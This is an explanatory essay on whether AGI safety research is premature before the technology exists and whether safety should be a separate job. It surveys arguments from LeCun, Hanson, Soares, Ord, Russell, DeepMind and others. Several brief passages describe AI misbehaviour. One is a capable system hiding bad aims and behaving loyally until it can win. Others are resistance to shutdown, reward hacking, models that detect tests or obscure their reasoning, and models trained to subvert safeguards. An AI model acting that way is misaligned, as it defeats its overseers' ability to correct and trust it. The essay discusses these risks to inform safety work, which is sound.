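# Whether AI safety research makes sense before the technology exists, and whether it should be a separate job

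## The two claims and what they are about

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with systems that people already use. Much of the rest deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, or with even more capable systems. Safety researchers work at the companies that build the most powerful models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities, nonprofit institutes and some government bodies. Some AI researchers object that work on the safety of future machines is too early to be useful, and some object that safety should not be a separate job.

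One common way to put the objection uses a starship. Nobody can make a starship safe before anyone has invented its engine, because nobody knows yet what will go wrong with it. And whoever does learn to build one will see to the air and the food without prompting, since a ship that kills its crew is no use to its owners. (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has made a similar comparison with turbojets.)

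### Two claims inside one argument

The starship argument contains two claims. The *timing claim*, about when the work can start, is that safety research cannot be useful until the technology, or at least its basic design, exists. The *integration claim*, about who does the work, is that safety is part of building useful AI and so should not be a separate role, team or field. The missing engine supports only the timing claim, and the air and food support only the integration claim.

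Evidence against one claim may not count against the other. If a paper from 2010 turned out to have prevented an accident in 2025, that would count against the timing claim, but not against the integration claim if the paper's author had spent the rest of 2010 making models faster.

Holding one claim also doesn't commit anyone to the other. A minister might see no point in funding studies of a machine that doesn't exist yet, but want an inspectorate, independent of the builders and able to stop them, from the day of the first prototype. She accepts the timing claim and rejects the integration claim. A research director might do the opposite, having every engineer spend a day a week on the likely failures of models two generations away but refusing to give anyone the title "safety researcher". Some people reject both claims. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*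 is by a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built things like guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The physicist has researched AGI safety full-time since then, which in practice rejects both claims.

Someone can also accept both claims for one kind of safety work and neither for another. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, came close to this. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI. He wrote that "it's infeasible to separate safety engineering from capabilities engineering", where safety engineering covers fail-safes, early warning systems and security protocols. He added that smarter-than-human machines might not resemble any existing software, which limits how far anyone can identify productive engineering approaches in advance.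 But he wanted new groups to form at once around alignment theory, the study of how in principle to direct a powerful system towards a chosen goal, because theory can be abstract enough to fit many possible designs. He compared the two kinds of work to parts of a flight to the Moon, where the escape system is a job for the rocket builders but somebody can work out orbits without a rocket. If he was right, whether safety research is premature depends on the kind of research.

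The integration claim has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, somebody has to aim at safety, and it should be the people who build the system. In the strong form, nobody has to aim at it, because a system that works well will turn out safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens with the thesis that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", which contradicts the strong form but is compatible with the weak one.

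### What the terms cover

*Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes misaligned systems as ones that "will aim to do things that we don't want them to do". Alignment is only part of safety. A model that helps a user design a weapon is doing what that user intends, but preventing such misuse is also a safety problem.

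"AI safety" is the term people disagree about most. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three conceptions of it:

- On the broadest, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software or on leaks of private data then counts as much as research on machines that escape human control.
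- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. They find this usage in the self-descriptions of several organisations, and they note that some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.
- On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

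Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest of these, partly because the boundary people draw around a field affects which projects get priority and which experts people listen to.

The choice of definition can settle the timing claim before anyone looks at evidence. Under the Safety Conception, the claim is irrelevant to much of the field, because deployed systems already do harm and researchers can study them now. The Engineering Conception mostly excludes theoretical work about hypothetical future machines, leaving the kind of work that Soares thought inseparable from building. The timing claim remains an open question mainly for severe harm from advanced systems, which is usually what both sides in this dispute mean by AI safety.

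Whether early safety research makes sense may depend on the kind of research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini sort it into non-empirical work on possible harms, empirical work on understanding current systems, and empirical work on making current systems less harmful. Only the non-empirical work can go ahead with no system to examine. The empirical work needs an existing model and raises a different doubt, which is whether lessons from today's model will apply to a later and stronger one.

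The boundary between safety and capabilities work is no clearer than the boundary of safety work itself. Both kinds of work are defined by their aims, and the same result can serve either aim. Soares conceded that a formal account of how a reasoner with limited computing power should handle uncertainty about mathematics, a subject of his own institute's research, might help people build more capable systems as well as align them. 80,000 Hours points out that much relevant academic work, such as research on inputs designed to fool a model, isn't labelled "safety". Any count of safety staff therefore depends on whether people are counted by the label, aim or results of their work.

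### What safety researchers do all week

The integration claim is about a job. 80,000 Hours places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical research. Empirical research involves experiments on current models and a lot of programming, while much of theoretical research is mathematics about how future systems might behave. There are fewer posts in theoretical research.

*What is it like doing AI safety work?* collects interviews from about 2022 with ten researchers, who were not a random sample. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week and tried to keep the other two workdays clear. He began the day by reading project messages and commenting where he had an idea. In meetings, he and his colleagues decided which experiment to run next or whether some code needed rewriting. When an experiment needed new data from human contractors, he built their interface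 and checked that they understood the task. Other experiments used existing data, and he changed the algorithm or its settings to improve performance. Ramana Kumar at DeepMind spent about half his time coding, reading and writing, alone or with one other person, and about half discussing projects and priorities in larger groups.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a more recent picture of laboratory work. Its sample projects include training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well they succeed, and building tools to test whether new "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) work. The team also examines models for worrying behaviour before release. Anthropic asks applicants for significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience but only "some familiarity"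 with safety research.

Work at institutes varies more. Justin Shovelain, who ran the AI strategy research organisation Convergence, said he spent roughly a day a week reading, a day on email and paperwork, one or two days on discussion and advising, one to one and a half days thinking alone, and half a day thinking aloud with a colleague. The work is quite different at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, open until 7 June 2026, is for a team that studies whether tests of AI systems stay reliable once models can recognise a test or obscure their reasoning. The team's researchers work in the office three days a week. They compare how easy it is to monitor the written reasoning of models from several companies. They also run experiments on freely available models, for example to reproduce the misalignment that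 can follow from reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. They may also review a company's argument that a new model is safe before the company decides whether to deploy it, and explain the findings to officials.

Safety researchers at universities work much like other academics. Scott Emmons, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, described a typical day: reading papers in the morning, a meeting with collaborators, email, the weekly lab meeting, a few hours of coding and some administration. He also advised undergraduates and reviewed other people's papers. Ethan Perez, who met an academic adviser every week, said he spent about a month choosing a question, one to six months running experiments on a computing cluster, and about a month on the final runs and the paper.

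Much of this is also a capabilities researcher's daily work. Safety and capabilities researchers both write code, launch training runs and argue about what the results mean, and an engineer could move between the jobs without learning a new trade. This makes the integration claim plausible. But some of the tasks would be harder to fold into product development. A company's own engineers cannot give the outside review that the AI Security Institute provides, and a team with a release date has little reason of its own to spend months training a model to defeat its safeguards.

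AI systems now do part of the job. The AI Security Institute lists the ability to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" among its job requirements. Anthropic had its model Claude devise and test remedies for ten alignment failures, including deception. It reports that these remedies closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours on the same problem, and Claude's methods scored higher than theirs. Unlike Claude, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so Anthropic treats the result less as a direct comparison than as a reason to let Claude find promising methods for people to refine.

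### Which technology does not exist yet

When Soares wrote in January 2016, no system resembled AGI, and he thought smarter-than-human machines might be many decades away. The timing claim applied then to nearly everything people meant by AGI safety, but it no longer does.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem and one of the most famous in mathematics (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*). The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models were still improving fast on tasks whose results a computer can check, but when METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America,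 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Whether such systems count as AGI depends on how much weight a definition gives to judgment relative to problem-solving. Either way, they exist, and anyone with access can run experiments on them.

People disagree about whether superintelligence, the usual word for systems far beyond human ability in general, already exists. Elon Musk declared on 22 November that it had arrived. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most seventeen-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours of practice. The people trying to build superintelligence mostly write about it as a future technology. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far such systems should exceed people, and safeguards that developers would have to demonstrate before each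 further step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes the essay to the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

So in late 2026 the timing claim has to be about superintelligence, and its wording allows safety research to start once the technology "or at least its basic design" exists. If superintelligence will be a stronger version of the present models, its basic design already exists and the claim gives no reason to wait. If it needs an invention nobody has made yet, safety researchers are in roughly the same position as Soares in 2016, though they have far more capable machines to practise on.

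## Arguments about working on a machine whose design is unknown

Suppose that superintelligence does need an invention nobody has made yet. One could then argue for leaving its safety until later. Machines fail in particular ways, such as a weld cracking, a valve sticking or a program reading feet as metres. Engineers make a machine safer by finding out which failures can happen to it and changing the design. Without a design, they have nothing to examine or change. Researchers who start anyway have to guess, and will probably guess wrong. They also spend money and working years that could have done more good once they had the machine to study.

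Much of ordinary engineering works like this, and people who reject the conclusion usually accept most of the steps. They mainly disagree about how much of safety depends on the design and how much time people will have between seeing the machine and needing it to be safe.

### The missing engine

The timing half of the starship argument has four steps:

1. To make a starship safe, engineers need to know how it can fail.
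2. How it can fail depends on how it works.
3. Nobody knows how it will work, because nobody has invented the engine.
4. So research on starship safety is useless today.

Nobody disputes that the design is unknown, but engineers can guard against failures they don't understand. Putting a rocket launch site far from towns protects them from explosions, including kinds nobody has thought of. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a similar approach for AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Besides trying to train a system to behave well, they would monitor it and restrict what it can reach, as a company might do with an employee it didn't trust. They can do this without knowing why the system might misbehave.

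How a ship fails also depends only partly on how it works. A leak is possible with an antimatter engine but not with a sail pushed by lasers. But any ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a one-gram grain of dust with a kinetic energy of ½mv², which is 0.5 × 0.001 × (3 × 10⁷)², or about 4.5 × 10¹¹ joules. That is roughly the energy of a hundred tonnes of TNT, so we can already tell that the ship will need some protection from dust, whatever engine it has. Keeping the crew's air breathable for decades in a sealed hull is also difficult whatever the engine, and a team could start work on that tomorrow in a sealed building on Earth.

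So the argument supports waiting only on safety work that depends on the engine, which is a narrower conclusion than people draw from it. How much AI safety work can be done sooner depends on which problems are like dust and air, in that they arise whatever the design. Supervision may be one. Shah and colleagues point out that people have difficulty supervising a system more capable than they are, and that the difficulty grows with the gap. That should hold for almost any design. Resistance to being switched off may be another, because a system with almost any long-term goal can't pursue it once it is off, and so has a reason to stop people switching it off. Both observations do more to identify a danger than to show how to protect against it.

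Soares thought theory could get further than this. He imagined a world that developed aircraft before it understood calculus or the motions of the planets, and that now wants to land people on the Moon. While its engineers struggle to get a rocket off the pad, its theorists ask at what angle and speed they would have to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. The engineers object that nobody will fire a rocket out of a cannon.

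Still, the theorists' question has a definite answer. To orbit just above the Earth's surface, the ball has to leave horizontally at √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. That is √(9.8 × 6,370,000), or about 7,900 metres per second. The answer doesn't depend on fuel or engines, and people who can't do this kind of calculation will miss the Moon however good their rocket is.

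Soares's candidate for the calculus of AI was a theory of reasoning with limited computing power. The best theories of rational choice assume an agent that already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real computer does, so researchers couldn't use those theories to predict what a real system would do. He worried that people without a better theory would aim wrongly and not notice, rather than that a particular system would break down. As a test of progress, he asked whether anyone could program an enormously powerful computer, given a factory and plenty of money, to reliably pursue even a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible.

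The flight analogy relies on hindsight, a weakness Soares partly admits. Readers already know that gravity acts on cannonballs and rockets alike, but the theorists in the story don't. He grants that fruitless subjects such as the aether would compete for their attention, with no obvious way to tell in advance which research was fruitless. Nobody knows whether minds follow any principle as general as gravity, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued that intelligence probably consists of a great many tools, each good for some things, with few big principles behind them. If he is right, theorists have little to discover before the tools exist.

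### Jets before the turbojet

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said he thought people were anxious about AI because they couldn't imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He compared this to asking someone in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody had invented the turbojet then, just as nobody had invented human-level AI in 2023, and turbojets eventually became extremely reliable.

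He gave a fuller version in a later post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. Before anyone works urgently on controlling machines much smarter than people, he wrote, they need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. This time he moved the date to 1925 and imagined somebody demanding urgent work on controlling jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. Such jets are now safe, he argued, because of decades of "careful engineering and iterative refinements", not a magical recipe. He expects AI to take years to get as smart as a cat and more years to get as smart as a person, with developers adjusting it for safety along the way.

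The post predicts that very capable AI is a long way off and says that things become safe through repeated correction. Even if the prediction is right, the view about safety could be wrong. Repeated correction works in aviation partly because a crash leaves everyone outside the plane alive to redesign the part that broke. LeCun's comparison holds for AI failures about as large as a plane crash.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks in a similar way. For most of them they favour "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and aim precautions at the ones they find. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a change that brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. But they don't think "observe and mitigate" is adequate for severe harm, by which they mean an incident bad enough to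 significantly harm humanity. Their example is from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had to rule this out by calculation, because a test would have risked causing it. This is a good example of safety work before the first trial, but a weaker one of safety work before the design, since the physicists already knew a lot about the bomb.

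LeCun has also said that AI won't take over the world, because people who fear this are projecting human nature onto machines. He told the Paris audience that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." That last remark is hard to reconcile with his comparison. To realise that a machine is unsafe before building it, somebody has to recognise the danger in its plans. LeCun could reply that the builders will do this as soon as they have plans, but they would still need to know what to look for.

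### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made the best-known remark of this kind in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He still put AGI among the "further out speculative worries" in 2023, when he and LeCun discussed a proposal to stop training more powerful models for six months (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He contrasted AGI with harms he considered real, some already happening.

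Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied to the Mars remark in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink there.

Ng's Martian problem, overcrowding, and Russell's, having nothing to breathe, each suit the case he is making. Mars would become overcrowded only after generations of settlement. By then the settlers would know far more about the planet than anyone on Earth does now, and they would have little use for our advice. Suffocation would kill the first crew within minutes, so they need an answer before they leave. Whether AI is more like overcrowding or suffocation depends on whether the danger builds up over decades of use or comes with the first very capable systems. Russell's analogy also assumes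 that people are already working to build such systems. That was easier to dispute in 2015 than it is now that OpenAI and Google DeepMind write plans for developing them.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson made a more careful argument about timing. He agreed that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort, and asked when that effort would do the most good. In general, he favored waiting because people will know more later and will have more to spend if they save their resources now. He allowed that there might be some special early leverage, meaning a chance to influence the outcome that will not come again, but he expected anyone who wanted to start early to say what that leverage was.

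To show how strong the default is, he imagined people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, addiction to social media or police invasions of privacy. They could have set up a field of nuclear safety, but it is hard to see what good that would have done. He called "building up a field way in advance" crazy. In his view, people should start building a field when the years left before anyone needs it roughly match the years it takes to build.

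Hanson also thought that people almost never imagine accidents usefully when they have only an abstract description of a system. Engineers do imagine accidents that never happen, and people who plan a large nuclear plant go through everything that could go wrong, one failure at a time and two together. But they have a particular plan in front of them, so they can ask what follows if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks.

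The main exception Hanson considered came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he had been arguing for more than ten years. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI goes from weak to unstoppable very quickly and in one place, so people can only influence it beforehand. Hanson accepted that this would justify early work. If such a leap took two centuries on average but could come in any year, the chance of it next year would be one in 200, which he thought was high enough to act on. But he considered the scenario unlikely. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and pointed to the pattern of citations to academic papers and the record of the best locomotives since about 1800. If AI also improves in small steps and still has a long way to go, next year's risk is far below one in 200.

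He thought there should always be some researchers, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start. He said a dozen might be enough, or perhaps a hundred. He was more bothered by the much larger number of people who talked about AI risk, because if they raised the alarm for decades and nothing happened, the public might not listen when the danger was real.

Whether to wait depends largely on when the technology will arrive. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that superintelligence could come within two to three years, though he allowed that it might take ten to twenty. If a research field takes 15 years to build, Hanson's rule would let people wait until 2104 to start one for a machine due in 2119. For a machine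 due in 2028, they would have had to start in 2013, six years before he advised them to wait. So someone who expects AI soon can accept his whole method and still reject his advice. His point about nuclear plants now applies mainly to machines that work differently from the present models.

### Solving problems as they appear

Hanson and LeCun expect people to notice problems in time to deal with them. Dileep George, an AI researcher who models his work on the human neocortex, expects the same if AGI develops gradually. Some safety researchers agree with him about how AGI will work but doubt that people will adapt, and they think the order of discoveries matters.

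In that picture, the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, while older parts of the brain such as the hypothalamus supply the drives that make a person want food or company. Anyone who builds AGI on this plan needs both the learning algorithm, which makes the machine capable, and the drives, which determine what it uses its capabilities for. If somebody works out the learning algorithm first and publishes it, other people can build capable machines without knowing how to make them care about human welfare. Some will, since a machine that doesn't care can still earn money. If somebody works out the drives first, builders will at least have good ones available when the learning algorithm arrives. The total amount of research could be the same either way.

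This replies to the timing claim only if researchers can study the drives before they understand the learning algorithm in detail. The safety researchers say they already know enough about such algorithms to begin. They also accept that they are betting on one kind of AGI. If AGI is instead developed from language models, which developers train quite differently, much of this work may not apply.

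Their doubts about adapting in time apply more widely. Few people pay attention to a new kind of algorithm while it performs worse than existing ones. The useful warning period begins when the algorithm causes problems everyone can see, and ends when it can escape human control for good. They think this period might last a couple of years, or no time at all. The trouble also doesn't have to grow steadily. A general planning a coup usually behaves loyally until he expects to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and improving on it each year. A capable system with bad aims would have the same reason to behave well.

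They add that people often fail to solve problems they can see. Doctors have millions of cancer patients to study, but cancer is still hard to cure. Climate change continues partly because the people who burn the fuel don't suffer most of the damage. These examples are weaker evidence than the coup, because a sceptic can point to visible problems that people did solve, such as smallpox, whereas nobody starts to solve a hidden one.

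### Betting on a design

Instead of waiting for the design, or looking for a theory that fits every design, researchers can guess what the design will be and work on that. Shah and colleagues do this openly. They concede a large part of the timing claim, writing that nobody could develop an effective strategy without a basic model of how AI will be built. Then they say what their model is, in five assumptions:

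- Developers will go on using the current approach for the foreseeable future. That means learning and search, with ever more computing power and data and with better algorithms.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be before the end of 2030.
- AI that does AI research could speed up progress, which would produce better AI researchers, and so on.
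- There will be no large, sudden jumps in general capability while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

They defend the first assumption in detail. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they find it plausible that this will continue until 2030, which would allow a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. A rival approach would have to compete for money and trained staff with the current one, which already has both, and they know of no rival that comes close. They don't claim that this argument is conclusive, since scientists have abandoned plenty of successful approaches.

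Because they assume AI might arrive soon, they concentrate on what they call "anytime" measures, which a developer could add to its present methods at short notice, and leave out foundational research that might take many years. Because they don't expect sudden jumps, they prepare only for the next several increases in scale. Their target is a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the special risks of superintelligence for later, arguing that nobody knows yet what capabilities it would have. This position is fairly close to Hanson's, except that they expect well-aligned AI to do much of the later research for them.

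They also say what would happen if they lost the bet. If the current approach stalled, much of their work would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away. A new approach would be worse, because many of their plans would no longer fit and, they write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach."

Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and has now co-founded a research organisation called Resolution. He told Reed that the leading companies plan to train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he expects a "phase shift" when systems pass human level. He said of the companies' evidence, "None of the data you have is on that distribution."

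One of Irving's reasons comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely but would write racist poems, so the good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. This is one story about an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. He and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, have disagreed about how far to rely on such improvement since they discussed the question at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

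Irving could be right about a phase shift even if Shah and colleagues are right that capability grows smoothly. A chess pupil may improve by the same amount every month, but once she is better than her teacher, he can no longer tell her which of her moves are mistakes. Alignment research also has less room for error than capabilities research. When a capabilities experiment produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again, but they might not be able to undo a serious alignment failure.

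Resolution therefore plans to add mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems expected from AI above human level. Irving thinks it would be useful to show that one family of methods fails under some condition where another works, because companies would then know which methods to abandon. He isn't looking for a complete proof of safety. His goal is close to what Soares wanted in 2016, except that Irving's theorists know which methods the companies intend to use.

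### Dividing the work between now and later

Two researchers have tried to treat the timing of such work more formally. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a paper of 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, assumed that work on threats to humanity's survival would go on for decades and asked which parts of it are worth more early and which late. He considered five effects:

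- *Nearsightedness* favours late work. The further off a danger is, the less people know about it, and the more of their effort will miss.
- *Course setting* favours early work, because a large effort is harder to redirect than a small one.
- *Self-improvement* also favours an early start, since someone who learns a skill now can use it for the rest of their career.
- *Growth* does too. A person who spends this year recruiting two others may get more than a year's work in return.
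- *Serial depth* is about steps that have to come one after another. If each of ten experiments depends on the last and takes a year, the series takes ten years however many people join.

Ord concluded that people should spend more of the following decade setting the course, improving their skills and growing in number, and leave more of the direct research on particular risks to later decades. This early work would provide some of the early leverage Hanson asked for, though Hanson would say that recruiting is only worthwhile when the need is near. The decade ended in 2024, so on Ord's schedule people should now be doing more of the direct research.

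Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, argued more firmly for early work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He assumed that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before, and that more people will work on the problem later. He concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come soon. If a risk comes early, only the few people who started early will have worked on it, so each person's work matters more than it would if the risk came late, after many others had joined.

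A small example, which is only an illustration, shows how this pulls against nearsightedness. Somebody has 100 units of labour and spends x of them early and the rest late. An amount L of relevant labour is worth ln(1 + L), so the first unit is worth about 0.69 and the hundredth about 0.01. Late work is fully relevant. Early work is relevant only to a degree r, between 0 and 1, because the people doing it have to guess at the design. With probability 0.1 the technology comes early and only the early work counts, which gives rx units of relevant labour. Otherwise it comes late and all the work counts, which gives rx + (100 − x). The expected value is

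0.1 ln(1 + rx) + 0.9 ln(1 + rx + 100 − x).

This is greatest where one more early unit adds as much in the first case as it costs in the second:

0.1r / (1 + rx) = 0.9(1 − r) / (101 − (1 − r)x).

Solving for x gives

x = 10.1/(1 − r) − 0.9/r.

At r = 0.3, the best x is 14.4 − 3.0, or about 11. This gives 3.4 units of relevant labour instead of none if the technology comes early, and 92 instead of 100 if it comes late. When r is below about 0.08, the formula gives a negative x, so the best plan is to do nothing early.

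Someone who thinks that early research is 30% as relevant as later research should therefore start now, and someone who thinks it is 5% as relevant should wait, even if they agree about everything else. Much of the dispute over starships and cannonballs is in effect about the size of r. The chance of an early arrival matters as well, as the best values of x show when it varies:

| Relevance of early work (r) | 1% chance of early arrival | 10% chance | 30% chance |
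|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 11 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 49 | 100 |

At a 1% chance, early work must be at least about half as relevant as late work to be worth doing. Hanson doubted that AI would come soon and that abstract work would help. Either doubt could justify waiting, so someone who wants an early start has to answer both. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His argument makes the first column harder to defend.

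The example is simplified in several ways. It fixes the total at 100 units, so saved money earns no interest and early researchers recruit nobody. It leaves out work that has to happen in sequence. It treats an early arrival as no more dangerous than a late one, although people would have had less time to prepare. It assumes that early work can't do harm, whereas Hanson feared that false alarms would. It also gives all early work the same relevance, although some projects are much more likely to prove relevant than others. Someone who thinks most early work is useless can still want to fund the few projects that look relevant whatever the design turns out to be.

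## The argument that safety is part of making AI useful

Whenever safety research starts, somebody has to do it. People who hold the integration claim think it should be whoever builds the AI, as part of building it. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system is useful only if it serves human needs.
2. A system that harms people doesn't serve their needs.
3. So anyone who builds useful AI is already doing safety work.
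4. So a separate safety role is redundant, or even harmful, because it lets everyone else treat safety as somebody else's job.

The first two steps sound like truisms, but only if "human needs" means the same thing in both. A program that clones voices serves a human need when a fraudster uses it to ring pensioners and pretend to be their grandson, but it harms the pensioners. If useful AI means AI that customers will pay for, it only has to avoid harming the customers. If it means AI that is good for everybody, safety is part of usefulness, but a company can make a lot of money from AI that isn't useful in this sense.

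Cars serve people's needs and also kill people, so whether a useful system has to be safe depends largely on what "safe" means. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a January 2023 workshop, lists several things people might mean by a safe AI system: that it does no harm, does more good than harm, or does less harm than the system it replaces. Cars are useful but unsafe by the first definition. Nearly everything useful is safe by the second, but so is a system that hurts many people, as long as it does more good than harm.

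The third step assumes that people who need something will manage to get it. Every restaurant needs a clean kitchen to stay in business, but customers still get food poisoning. Even if all builders did safety work, it wouldn't follow that nobody should specialise in it. Companies hire auditors even though every manager is supposed to keep honest accounts.

These objections do not refute the weaker claim that builders have to aim at safety and can't expect it to come automatically. Most people who defend integration have a better argument than the four steps.

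### Bridges and fusion reactors

People usually credit Stuart Russell with the best-known version of this argument. He pointed out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a separate subject from building bridges. Wiblin and Harris (2019) report in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* that Russell even suggested retiring the term "AI safety research" if this view is right. Wiblin's interviewee, Pushmeet Kohli, who led a DeepMind team working on making AI safe and robust, agreed with the comparison.

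Kohli disagreed with people who think safety takes away from the real work. He imagined two people setting out to drive around the world. Over a single kilometre it hardly matters whether they wear seatbelts, but the one who finishes the journey will probably be wearing one. Suppose the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000 per kilometre. Over 40,000 kilometres it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000, or about one in three, so a driver who wants to finish has good reason to wear a seatbelt.

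But a seatbelt protects the person who decides whether to wear it, not pedestrians. A driver who cares only about finishing the race has much less reason to buy anything that protects pedestrians. He also has little reason to wear a seatbelt if the race is short, and a developer trying to release a model before its competitors is in roughly that position.

Russell used this kind of comparison to demand more safety work. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) was a reply to people who thought worries about AI were overblown. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quotes, he wrote that the right response was "to change the goals of the field itself", from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He called alignment an intrinsic part of AI, just as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. In the slides for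 a talk, he asked whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. He wanted the whole field to take on a problem it had neglected, which is quite different from citing the bridges as a reason to close a safety team.

Fusion researchers also can't neglect containment, because a reactor without it produces no power. When the hot plasma touches the reactor wall, it cools and the reaction stops. Similarly, a collapsed bridge can't carry traffic. In both fields an unsafe product is obviously useless, but it is not clear that this is true of AI.

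Steven Byrnes, the physicist who left an engineering firm for AGI safety, describes another difference in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* A bridge designer knows exactly what the bridge is supposed to do, down to how far it may sway under a given load and wind. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos instructions in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of that business yet. Such an AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners couldn't.

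Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took the opposite view in 2022 and wanted people to write the specification, with hundreds of pages on how a system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes doubts that the length would help, because a clever system that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however many rules there are. A system that reliably obeys their spirit could manage with a single rule against doing bad things. Nobody knows how to build either kind of system to an engineer's standard of reliability.

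Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, holds a view closer to Achiam's. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he argues that an AI should follow a detailed specification exactly where it is clear, and otherwise do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He prefers this to an AI that reasons from grand moral principles, partly because we already govern countries and companies with long collections of rules and courts to interpret them. But he concedes that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough for high stakes.

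Byrnes still thinks AI developers need at least the methods of bridge builders, because the first AGIs able to seize power will have to behave well the first time they get the chance. He also thinks existing AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such work, and mostly lack the desire. On that view, leaving safety to these companies is a problem because they don't work like bridge engineers.

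### Safety in the design

In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for AI systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasted this with fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to improve how today's language models behave. His proposed system would learn a model of how the world works and use it to plan actions that fulfil an objective. Its guardrails would be further objectives that every plan has to satisfy.

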